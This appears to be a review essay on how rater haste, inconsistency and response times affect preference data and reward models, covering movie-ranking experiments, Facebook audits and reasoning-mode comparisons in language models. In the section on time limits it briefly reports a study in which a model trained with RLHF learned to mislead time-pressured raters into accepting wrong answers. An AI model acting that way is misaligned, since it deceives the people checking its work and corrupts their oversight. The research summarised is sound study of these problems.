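| Drift towards *A* | Picks *A*, threshold 3 | Average time | Picks *A*, threshold 1.5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 9.0 s | 50% | 2.3 s |
| 0.1 | 65% | 8.7 s | 57% | 2.2 s |
| 1/3 | 88% | 6.9 s | 73% | 2.1 s |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.0 s | 95% | 1.4 s |

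Both raters take longest on close calls, and these slow answers are also their least reliable, even though a long response time can look like a sign of deep thought.

In this model, if a rater judges the same pair repeatedly with the same threshold and preference, her choice and her response time are statistically independent, so her slow answers are exactly as reliable as her quick ones. Her response times vary only because of noise. To become more reliable, she has to raise her threshold.

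Raising the threshold is the closest thing in the model to reflection, but a single response time isn't enough to tell whether a rater has a high threshold. The rater with a threshold of 3 averages 8.7 seconds on a pair with a drift of 0.1, and picks the answer she prefers 65% of the time. A more cautious rater with a threshold of 6 also averages 8.7 seconds on a pair with a drift of 0.69, but picks the answer she prefers more than 99.9% of the time.

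The model can also be used to compare a few careful labels with many quick ones. For close calls, one label at a threshold of 3 is worth about four at a threshold of 1.5, and it takes four times as long to decide. The deciding time is therefore about the same either way, but someone also has to read the answers before giving each label. If reading takes 40 seconds, one careful label takes 49 seconds in total and the four quick ones take 169. So when the texts are long, it makes little sense to hurry a rater who has already read them.

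All of this assumes that haste lowers the threshold without changing the drift. Haste would then flatten preferences but not reverse them. The driving experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues fit this pattern, though driving errors could also explain the results. But people also use time to notice things. A rater may like the more confident answer until she realises that it's false, which reverses her drift. This change is probably what most people mean by reflection, and the simple model doesn't account for it.

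### Learning rewards from choices and times

If close calls are slow, then response times contain some information about how strong a preference is, which a bare choice leaves out. The evidence at the moment of decision is the drift multiplied by the time taken, plus noise that averages zero. It is also always +*a* or −*a*. If *Y* is +1 for *A* and −1 for *B*, taking averages gives

$$r = \frac{a\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

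In the table row with a drift of 1/3, the average of *Y* is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Multiplying this by the threshold of 3 and dividing by 6.9 seconds gives 0.33, which matches the drift.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this identity into a training method. Most pairs get a single label, so the developer has to estimate each pair's average response time from other pairs, and errors in those estimates would carry over into the rewards. They design a loss function in which small errors in the estimated times and in a rough first guess at the rewards affect the learned rewards only through their product. If both are off by 10%, the distortion is on the order of 1%.

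They prove that when rewards are a linear function of known features, the statistical error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. With response times, the error grows far more slowly. We can use their formulas to compare how many labels the two methods need to measure a preference equally well when raters judge a single pair repeatedly. When raters pick one answer 88% of the time, the choice-only method needs 1.8 times as many labels. When they pick it 99.8% of the time, it needs about 34 times as many, because the choices are nearly all the same and only the times can be used to measure how lopsided the preference is. At 55%, response times reduce the number of labels needed by less than 1%, so they help least with close calls, where a developer might most want help.

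The proofs assume that the drift-diffusion model is right and that all raters share one set of preferences. The experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including image comparisons.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that raters share the same preferences. Suppose 60% of a group prefer *A* with a drift of 1/3 and 40% prefer *B* with a drift of 1, all with a threshold of 3. *A* wins 53% of the comparisons, but the average drift is 0.2 towards *B*. *A* would also win 53% in a group where everyone very slightly preferred it. A developer who sees only the choices can't tell the two groups apart, however many labels she collects. This is the problem Siththaranjan and colleagues described with Borda counts, which count each choice the same however much the person cares.

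Response times separate the groups. In the divided group, votes for *B* take 3.6 seconds on average and votes for *A* take 6.8, whereas in the group with only slight preferences all votes take about 9 seconds. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time alone, with the largest weights on very quick choices. They prove that if the developer knows the threshold, the weighted average of the choices is an unbiased estimate of the average preference for any mix of raters. If she doesn't know the threshold, she can estimate it from the same response times. The method works even when each rater is anonymous and answers only once. On real choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, it matched a version given the threshold in advance, while the method that uses only choices remained biased.

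The method's weakness is that it assumes everyone has the same threshold. If the supporters of *B* are hasty people with a threshold of 1.5, they'll answer in a little over two seconds even when they barely care. The method would treat their speed as a sign of strong preference and give them extra influence over the reward. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for thresholds that differ, but a developer with one answer per person has little information for making them. In an ordinary labeling project, the quickest raters may also be the most careless.

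Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that has to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer that sees only choices will mispredict some people even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times removes the error. The theorem rules out only models that convert choices into preferences with a single fixed linear rule, so it does not establish the fundamental limit on learning from binary labels that they describe. Under the same assumptions, logistic regression can recover one person's preferences from enough binary choices.

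Their experiments suggest that the benefit extends to a more realistic network. On simulated raters unlike any in training, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted 69% of choices correctly without response times and 88% with them. On raters like those in training, adding response times lowered its accuracy slightly, from 93% to 91%. The real data came from 42 people who chose between gambles over food. For people outside the training data, response times raised accuracy with 16 examples from 63% to 71%. This is encouraging, but people choosing between a few familiar foods spend little of their response time reading.

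### Response times in real language data

Raters of chatbot answers have to read a lot, which may obscure what their response times reveal about how strongly they prefer one answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers with four judgments per pair, from a pool of 227 raters. Its method assumes much less than the ones above. It sorts each rater's comparisons by time and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the pairs she decided faster. Comparing each rater only with herself keeps a naturally slow person from looking indifferent to everything.

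In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, the method matched a standard Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. The results on MultiPref were quite different.

| How the method ranked preferences by strength | Score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
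| Strength that the rater stated | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Response times worked no better than a random order as a measure of preference strength, and both worked worse than ignoring strength. Kaufmann and colleagues then used agreement among raters as a proxy for the true strength of preference. Its correlation with response time was −0.05 overall, with a median of −0.08 within individual raters' work. The drift-diffusion model predicts a negative correlation, but one this small accounts for less than 1% of the variation in response times. Text length had a median correlation of +0.47 with response time, which accounts for about 22%.

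The true signal may be somewhat stronger, because four raters can measure the strength of a preference only crudely. MultiPref raters also had to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and write justifications, so the logged times cover more than the choice itself. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a simple forced choice.

But even a perfect recording of decision time would be noisy. In the model above, a rater with a threshold of 3 takes 9 seconds on average to decide a tie, with a standard deviation of about 7 seconds. For a pair with a drift of 1/3, the average is 6.9 seconds and the standard deviation about 5. Nobody could tell from one response to each pair which was the closer call. Reading adds another 40 seconds, which vary from pair to pair, so it isn't surprising that response times reveal so little about how close the call was. On this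 evidence, a developer who wants to know how strong a preference is should ask several raters about the same pair, though that multiplies the cost. She certainly shouldn't throw out quick labels in the belief that slow ones reflect more thought.

### Labels that change on a second look

Repeating a question shows more directly how settled a judgment is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten raters came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

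Suppose a rater has a usual preference on each pair and follows it with probability *p* each time. She then gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which matches the 68% figure when *p* is 0.8. On that simple assumption, one label in five goes against the rater's usual preference. Labels that called an answer only slightly better were especially inconsistent, as the drift-diffusion model would predict for close calls. The researchers ended up testing their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better.

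Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found bigger swings in two public datasets where people score single items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical words.

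These are extreme cases, but milder ones are common. When someone in PRISM scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. In PluriHarms, a rater's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. The inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits did little to predict it, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring.

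Inconsistent raters can shift the average rating as well as add noise, and collecting more labels reduces only the noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. A safety filter trained on the remaining labels would presumably be stricter, though the researchers leave open whether dropping these raters improves a reward model.

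Part of the pattern may come from the scale. If a rater scores nearly everything above 90, her repeat scores for the same item can rarely differ by 15 points, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. Dropping any group of raters would also flip some close verdicts. The result still matters to developers because seemingly routine data cleaning can change what the system learns about harm. It is also unclear whether such unstable scores reflect anyone's values.

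Raters may not keep track of what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers online. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the answer the person had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why it was better. In 91% of these 200 cases, people didn't object and explained a choice they hadn't made. One participant picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". These explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from timing.

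The experiment is a good reason to be wary of explanations that raters give afterwards, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since people made them before the swap. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the person said so in the explanation, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was off. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people took about five minutes to talk through a judgment that had taken them less than one, and some of that reasoning may have played no part in the label. Asking for detail during the comparison looks safer and can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking the passages that raters liked and disliked added only 9% to the time, probably because they already had to work out their reasons to rank such difficult answers.

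Wu also reversed some labels on purpose and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on new comparisons, so an ordinary accuracy check would barely detect the damage. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers also shrank. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. Hurried raters also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but their mistakes should do less harm than Wu's reversals. Wu reversed every label in the group, while a hurried rater would still get at least about half of the near-ties right.

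### Time limits and strain

Haste can do more damage when a model learns to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers within a time limit. After RLHF, the model persuaded them to accept more wrong answers, but it did not get better at the tasks. A persuasive false answer pulls the rater's drift in the wrong direction, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. The experiment didn't compare raters given more and less time, so it doesn't show how much a longer limit would help.

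Raters may also be tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes which answers people reward. Raters might also review disturbing content for the same company, or encounter it in the preference task itself. Many raters work under similar conditions, so the effect could push their labels in the same direction. Suppose unstrained raters choose a soothing answer over a blunt one half the time, while strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, the soothing answer wins 56% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.24 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce that difference.

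Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They list five predictions and outline a pilot study of publicly available models, which would look for signs such as strong emotional validation early in a reply. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. A study of models' replies also couldn't trace a soothing style to strained raters, because relaxed raters may like to be soothed too. Records of each rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks would be more useful evidence, but preference datasets rarely include them.

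None of these studies randomly assigned raters to different time limits, trained a system on each set of labels, and compared the results. Researchers have trained algorithms on rushed choices of movies, but judging a chatbot's answer involves reading and checking as well as taste. For language models, both groups would need to judge the same pairs of answers, with a time limit that starts only after they finish reading. The developer would also have to keep late labels, since discarding them would favor quick raters. A separate panel, or a test with known right answers, could then score the trained systems.

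The experiment should compare the two sets at equal cost as well as at equal size, because a developer could buy about ten one-minute labels for the price of one ten-minute label. If haste only lowers raters' thresholds for deciding, the system trained on quick labels should catch up as it gets more of them. If haste changes what raters notice, the system will settle on a different policy even with more labels.

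## Algorithms trained on hurried and on considered choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) came close to that experiment in *Automating Automaticity*, a study of movie choices. They had some people choose in a hurry and others take their time, then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. They wanted to know whether haste makes people favour recommendations from people like themselves, and whether an algorithm trained on hurried choices picks up the extra bias.

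### A model of bias in fast and slow choices

Suppose a user scrolls through posts or reviews, some from members of her own group and some from outsiders. Agan and colleagues set the probability that she picks item *s* at

$$P(\text{pick } s) = \sigma\big(u(s)\,(1 - b_f\, g_s)\big)$$

Here *u*(*s*) is how much she would value the item, *g*ₛ is 1 for an outsider's item and 0 otherwise, and *b*_f is her bias in setting *f*. In the model, the bias is larger in fast settings than in slow ones, where it may be zero. She picks an item with a value of 1 73% of the time when it comes from her own group. When it comes from an outsider, she picks it 69% of the time with a bias of 0.2, and 62% with a bias of 0.5.

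The formula fails for items she usually passes over. Their value is negative, so shrinking it towards zero makes her more likely to pick an outsider's item. People in the movie experiments picked fewer than one in five of the movies they saw, so a fixed penalty, *u*(*s*) − *b*_f *g*ₛ, captures the idea better. It still predicts that haste increases bias. A reward model fitted to such choices would learn the penalty as part of the reward.

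Agan and colleagues call slow choices "preferences" for convenience. They accept that slow choices can be prejudiced too, and that nobody can know for certain what someone truly prefers.

### The movie experiments

Participants browsed up to 42 movies, three at a time, and picked four. They later got a link to watch one of their picks. The movies came with real reviews, but Agan and colleagues put random names on them, such as Jamal F. or Meredith H., to suggest the reviewer's race and gender. Reviewers counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. The hurried group had 5 minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a fast clock that counted milliseconds. The other group had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a slower clock.

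Agan and colleagues then trained one ranker on each group's choices, using 70% of the participants. Both rankers were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each predicted a user's picks from ten facts about the user, the movie and the reviewer, including the reviewer's race and gender. Both ranked movies for the same remaining participants, so any difference between the rankings came from the training data.

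| Experiment | Time limit | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (981 people) | 15 minutes | 1.4 points | About 1 slot |
| | 5 minutes | 3.1 points | 2.7 slots |
| Second (753 white men) | 15 minutes | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 slots |
| | 5 minutes | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 slots |

In the first experiment, people favoured their own group about twice as much when hurried. The difference between the conditions in the paper's regression is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, which is just significant. In the second experiment, people favoured their own group slightly less when hurried. The average of the two results, weighted by precision, is about 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.6, so it isn't certain that haste affected people's choices. The second experiment was a weak test, though,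 because for a white man only non-white women counted as outsiders, and their names appeared on just 15% of the reviews.

The time pressure was also mild. In the first experiment, the hurried group took 3.8 minutes on average, about 9 seconds per movie seen, and the other group took 5.7 minutes, about 13 seconds per movie. One participant called the timer "kind of scary", so stress may explain part of any effect, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest for strained raters.

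In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) describes two follow-up experiments, each with 1,600 white men. One keeps the 5-minute limit, and the other cuts it to 1 minute because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registration, last updated on 18 July 2025, lists no results. Each experiment is large enough to detect a difference of 2.1 points, the size of the effect in the original experiment, but would probably miss a difference of 1.1 points.

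### Bias that appears only in the ranking

In the second experiment, both rankers favoured own-group reviewers even though people's choices showed no detectable bias. Agan and colleagues explain how this can happen.

A ranking algorithm represents each item only by its recorded features, so if users avoid a few outsiders' reviews, it may rank every outsider's review lower. It also pools data across users, so people with no bias of their own can get a biased ranking.

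Averaging also removes noise from influences missing from the data, such as a user's mood, which can hide a small group difference. The group difference then makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, own-group items have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary between items, with a standard deviation of 1 point from recorded features and 5 points from everything else. If you draw one item from each group at random, the own-group item has the higher actual click rate only 56% of the time, but the higher predicted click rate 76% of the time. A ranker that sorts by predicted click rate therefore puts own-group items first more consistently than their actual click rates would justify.

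The simulation also shows that a statistical test detects the group difference more easily in predictions than in clicks. With 100 items, the average p-value is 0.37 for clicks and 0.08 for predictions. This greater sensitivity is partly misleading, because even if users had no bias, one group would get slightly more clicks by chance, and the predictions would reproduce that difference in full while removing most of the noise. In the simulation's setup, the difference would then be statistically significant about 70% of the time.

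The rankings in the second experiment don't prove that the participants had a hidden bias. The significance tests take each trained ranker as given and don't allow for how much it might change with a new sample of people. Training many rankers on data from resampled participants would show whether hurried choices reliably produce more bias. A skewed ranking affects users whether prejudice or chance caused it.

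In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues showed how such a ranking can influence people. The 757 participants, all white men, had 5 minutes to choose. Some saw the movies in random order, and others saw them in the order produced by the ranker trained on the second experiment's hurried data. This ranker put own-group reviews 8.3 slots higher on average, about the same boost it gave a user's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in people's choices was 0.9 points with the random order and 3.6 points with the ranker's order. Those who saw the ranker's order knew that it reflected what they would probably like, which may have made them trust the top of the list. If a platform retrained its ranker on these choices, the bias could grow with each round.

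### Two algorithms at Facebook

Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms in 2020 to see whether the same thing happens on a real platform. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns partly from quick reactions such as likes. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users presumably think a little longer before adding one. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more about adding friends, but the difference on a combined index was only 0.22 standard deviations.

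In the United States, 662 people shared their screens over Zoom and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 posts in their News Feed. An assistant recorded the apparent race of each poster. When users wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed ranked the one from a friend of their own race 1.2 slots higher on average. For comparison, posts that users wanted to see one standard deviation more ranked 1.7 slots higher. Users rated posts from friends of their own race and friends of other races about equally. Of these people, 436 also went through their friend suggestions, which showed no detectable advantage for people of the user's own race.

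An audit of about 200 people in India, which defined groups by religion, found similar results. Posts by friends of the user's own religion ranked 1.1 slots higher. Friend suggestions again showed no clear difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of 0.8 slots.

The audits add real users, a real platform and a second country, but they can't isolate the effect of speed. The two algorithms rank different things and use different signals, and nobody outside Facebook could inspect them. Participants also rated how much they wanted to see each post and how familiar each suggested friend was, so the two analyses control for different things. News Feed might favour close friends, who often share a user's race or religion. Agan and colleagues found that family members didn't explain the result in the United States, but closeness among other friends could still matter.

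### Correcting for haste

Agan and colleagues propose two corrections that a platform could make without slowing users down. It could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn to predict where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. Or it could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and extrapolate from the difference to what people would choose on reflection.

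To extrapolate, the platform would also need to know, or assume, how much automatic bias remains in the slower behaviour. In the first movie experiment, the own-group advantage was 3.1 points with 5 minutes and 1.4 points with 15. These two measurements don't show whether the remaining 1.4 points are a bias that would disappear with still more thought or a preference that people would stand by.

The survey method avoids this problem by treating people's answers as the truth. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well people can say what they want.

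### What people say they value and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers in the PRISM dataset. Before any conversation, 1,396 people used sliders to say how important it was for an AI's answers to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

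Answer length was the strongest predictor of ratings, although the survey didn't ask about it. Among answers to the same prompt, being one standard deviation longer was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after accounting for the model and other features of the text. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and the use of caveats with almost none. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so the association doesn't prove that raters mistook padding for quality.

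Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for how informative an answer was. People who cared more about a quality gave its text feature only slightly more weight in their ratings (0.09 points per standard deviation of stated importance), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then measured each quality by other participants' opinions of each model, and the effect was much larger. People who said creativity mattered, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Across the seven qualities, the average effect was 0.93 points and clearly significant. People's stated priorities are therefore related to how they rate models, but a developer who measures informativeness with a word count will probably miss the connection.

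Specific requests were more useful for predicting how people would respond to length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. But personal information did little to predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. A model that ignored individual differences got 65.8% of these comparisons right. Adding people's stated priorities didn't help, and adding requests from their other conversations raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no personal information, was 1.11 points more accurate.

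This result is a warning for anyone who wants to correct quick choices with a survey, because an abstract answer isn't necessarily a more considered one. Moving a slider may take less thought than reading and rating four answers. But Chen and colleagues didn't analyse how long either took, so their study doesn't compare fast and slow judgments.

### Asking people to reflect first

A developer could instead help people think before recording their judgments. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a chat system to do this. In their first study, 21 people at a university watched a simulated agent collect apples among four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

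The participant first explained her verdicts on a few examples. A language model then guessed her rule and suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent picked up litter. She responded to these suggestions, revised her earlier explanations if she wished, and explained an example that was hard for the model to classify. A language model prompted with the whole conversation then served as her personal reward model. A baseline used only the explanations she gave before reflecting.

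In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in accidents where someone would be harmed either way. After the dialogue, everyone in both studies labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward models and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

| How the reward model learned | Accuracy on respect (21 people) | Accuracy on driving dilemmas (9 people) |
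|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The accuracy figures for respect weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27).

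In the driving study, however, 30 plain labels took about 7 minutes and produced a more accurate model than the dialogue, which took 18 minutes on average. The network's task was easier there because it received a ready-made list of each dilemma's features. When it received pictures instead, its accuracy with one person's labels fell to 67%. For respect, where people disagreed more about what mattered, the 16-minute dialogue did better than 30 labels, which took about 8 minutes.

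The benefit of reflection is also hard to interpret because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Several people in the first study said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The baseline used their earlier explanations but was tested on their later labels, so it may have scored lower because it accurately captured what they used to think. The dialogue may have helped people discover their values or given them new ones. A fairer test would give a second group the same amount of time without suggestions and ask everyone to label the cases again a week later.

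The reflective model may also have had more information than the baseline. In the 2024 paper, the baseline leaves out everything participants said after the first explanations, including their judgment of the hard example. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 version of the same work, describes a baseline that includes examples from both stages. If the 2024 description is right, some of the gain may come from the extra example.

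### The missing comparison

All this work concerns how people produce the training data, and none of it varies how fast the trained system must act. The two rankers in Agan and colleagues' study used the same method and could score a movie equally quickly. Blair and colleagues tested reward models without training an agent on them.

Testing the mismatch itself would take four systems, one for each combination of hurried or considered labels with a fast or slow policy. If *Q* is a system's score on a common test, the quantity of interest is

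$$\big[Q(\text{considered}, \text{slow}) - Q(\text{considered}, \text{fast})\big] - \big[Q(\text{hurried}, \text{slow}) - Q(\text{hurried}, \text{fast})\big]$$

A positive value would mean that a lack of thinking time hurts a policy's performance more when the policy learned from considered labels. A value near zero would mean that developers can choose the labels and the speed separately. Considered labels could still be better, but by about the same amount for fast and slow policies. The movie experiments compare only the two fast systems and measure bias rather than overall quality.

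## Language models compared with and without reasoning

Many language models can run with the same weights in direct mode or in reasoning mode, where they write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model gives different answers in the two modes, its size and training data can't be the cause, so the reasoning probably affects what the policy does. The movie experiments lack this comparison, which keeps the labels the same and changes only the policy's time to think.

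Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning has limits. A model that practised mostly with reasoning may give worse direct answers than one trained only to answer fast. Reasoning can also change an answer without improving it. And the comparison fails if the model reasons in both modes, which is common.

### Getting a direct answer

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons of answers with and without written reasoning. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. To see how much this mattered, they gave 29 open-weight models questions in maths, logic and language under three conditions.

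1. With *chain-of-thought*, the prompt told the model to think step by step.
2. For a *requested* direct answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
3. For a *forced* direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens.

When the prompt only asked for a direct answer, 32 to 43% of replies were longer than 16 tokens, depending on the benchmark. On the maths questions, about two thirds of these long replies contained a step of reasoning. Models still gave long replies a third of the time when told not to show any working "under any circumstances".

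The problem also affects strong models. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition maths with its reasoning switched off. Chain-of-thought improved its score by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Of the requested answers, 79% were long. If those were already as good as chain-of-thought answers, only the other 21% could improve, and the expected gain would be 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

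For about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline also changed which model appeared to gain more from reasoning. On the maths questions, models were more likely to answer at length when the question was hard. Using requested answers as the baseline therefore hides the effect of reasoning most on hard questions, where the effect is likely to be largest.

Forcing has drawbacks too, since writing the start of a model's reply and cutting the reply short can change the answer for reasons unrelated to thinking time. The flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, as Ariel and colleagues note. Anyone testing these models therefore has to ask for a direct answer or write the start of one for the model.

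How often a model reasons explicitly depends heavily on the format of the question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that they reasoned explicitly least often on yes-or-no questions, more often on multiple-choice questions, and most often on open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. When five models were strictly instructed to give only the answer on open-ended tasks, they did so about 40% of the time on average, and the instructions lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

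Tests that offer a choice between two options, as most moral tests do, are less affected by a model's habit of reasoning within its replies. But a voice assistant's replies are mostly open-ended. If its model has this habit, the assistant will either reason out loud to the caller or lose accuracy when the developer makes it stop.

### Moral verdicts

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models, with and without reasoning. The scenarios included trolley problems, questions about loyalty and authority, and current issues such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and said which ethical framework it had applied, such as utilitarian or deontological. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and allowed no preamble. A model writes its answer in order, so if it gave the verdict first, the explanation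 couldn't influence it. This separates the condition without reasoning from the one with reasoning more clearly than many comparisons do.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

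The amount of reasoning varied 80-fold, so these rows don't measure the same thing. Claude's reasoning was only 33 tokens long, a sentence or two, so its 1% result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini 3 Flash has no true direct mode, so Madur compared minimal thinking with low thinking.

Chance could explain some of the changes. Madur collected three answers per scenario in each mode and compared the majority verdicts. Even within one mode, the three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model is equally likely to give either verdict on a scenario, its three answers will disagree three quarters of the time, and the majorities from two separate sets of three will differ half the time. Seven disagreements would therefore suggest about 9 such scenarios, and 4 or 5 of their majority verdicts could change between modes even if reasoning had no effect. The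 8% and 9% in the table are probably more than noise, but the smaller figures may not be.

An experimenter can remove the noise by asking each question twice in each mode. Suppose a model approves of an action with probability *p* in direct mode and *q* in reasoning mode. One answer from each mode will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers from the same mode will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

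$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

which is the square of the real shift. If reasoning raises approval from 50% to 70%, for example, answers from different modes differ half the time, but answers from the same mode already differ 46% of the time. The remaining 4% is 0.2 squared.

The models' disagreements were concentrated in 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge dilemma, harmless violations of taboos, torture to find a bomb, and autonomous weapons. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs among the five models agreed in direct mode, compared with 6.7 in reasoning mode. Madur presents this as a sign that reasoning narrows disagreement, but does so cautiously because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the paper.

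Another reason for caution is that Madur selected these 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them in direct mode. Some of that disagreement was probably chance and would fade on a second attempt even without reasoning. For the same reason, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should lose their consensus, and four did. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to 91%.

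If Greene's model of human judgment applied to language models, we would expect their answers to be more utilitarian after reasoning. The share of its own judgments that DeepSeek labeled utilitarian rose from 43% without reasoning to 48% with it, and GPT-5.5's share rose from 30% to 34%, but neither change was statistically significant. The shares for the other three models barely changed.

Reasoning may have made some models fairer. Madur wrote three versions of each of ten cases, changing only details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three cases in direct mode and one in reasoning mode, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. No model became less consistent. But the total difference is only four cases, so the finding needs a much larger test.

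### Cooperation

The largest reported effects of reasoning come from economic games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game in which it could contribute all of its 100 points or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when the prompt required 15 steps of reasoning first.

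The content of those steps may matter more than their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that gives itself that instruction will tend to keep its points. The rules of the game don't say whether a player should maximise its own points, the group's or something else, so the model has to choose a goal as it reasons. If GPT-4o had included a step asking what would be best for the group, longer reasoning might have led to more cooperation.

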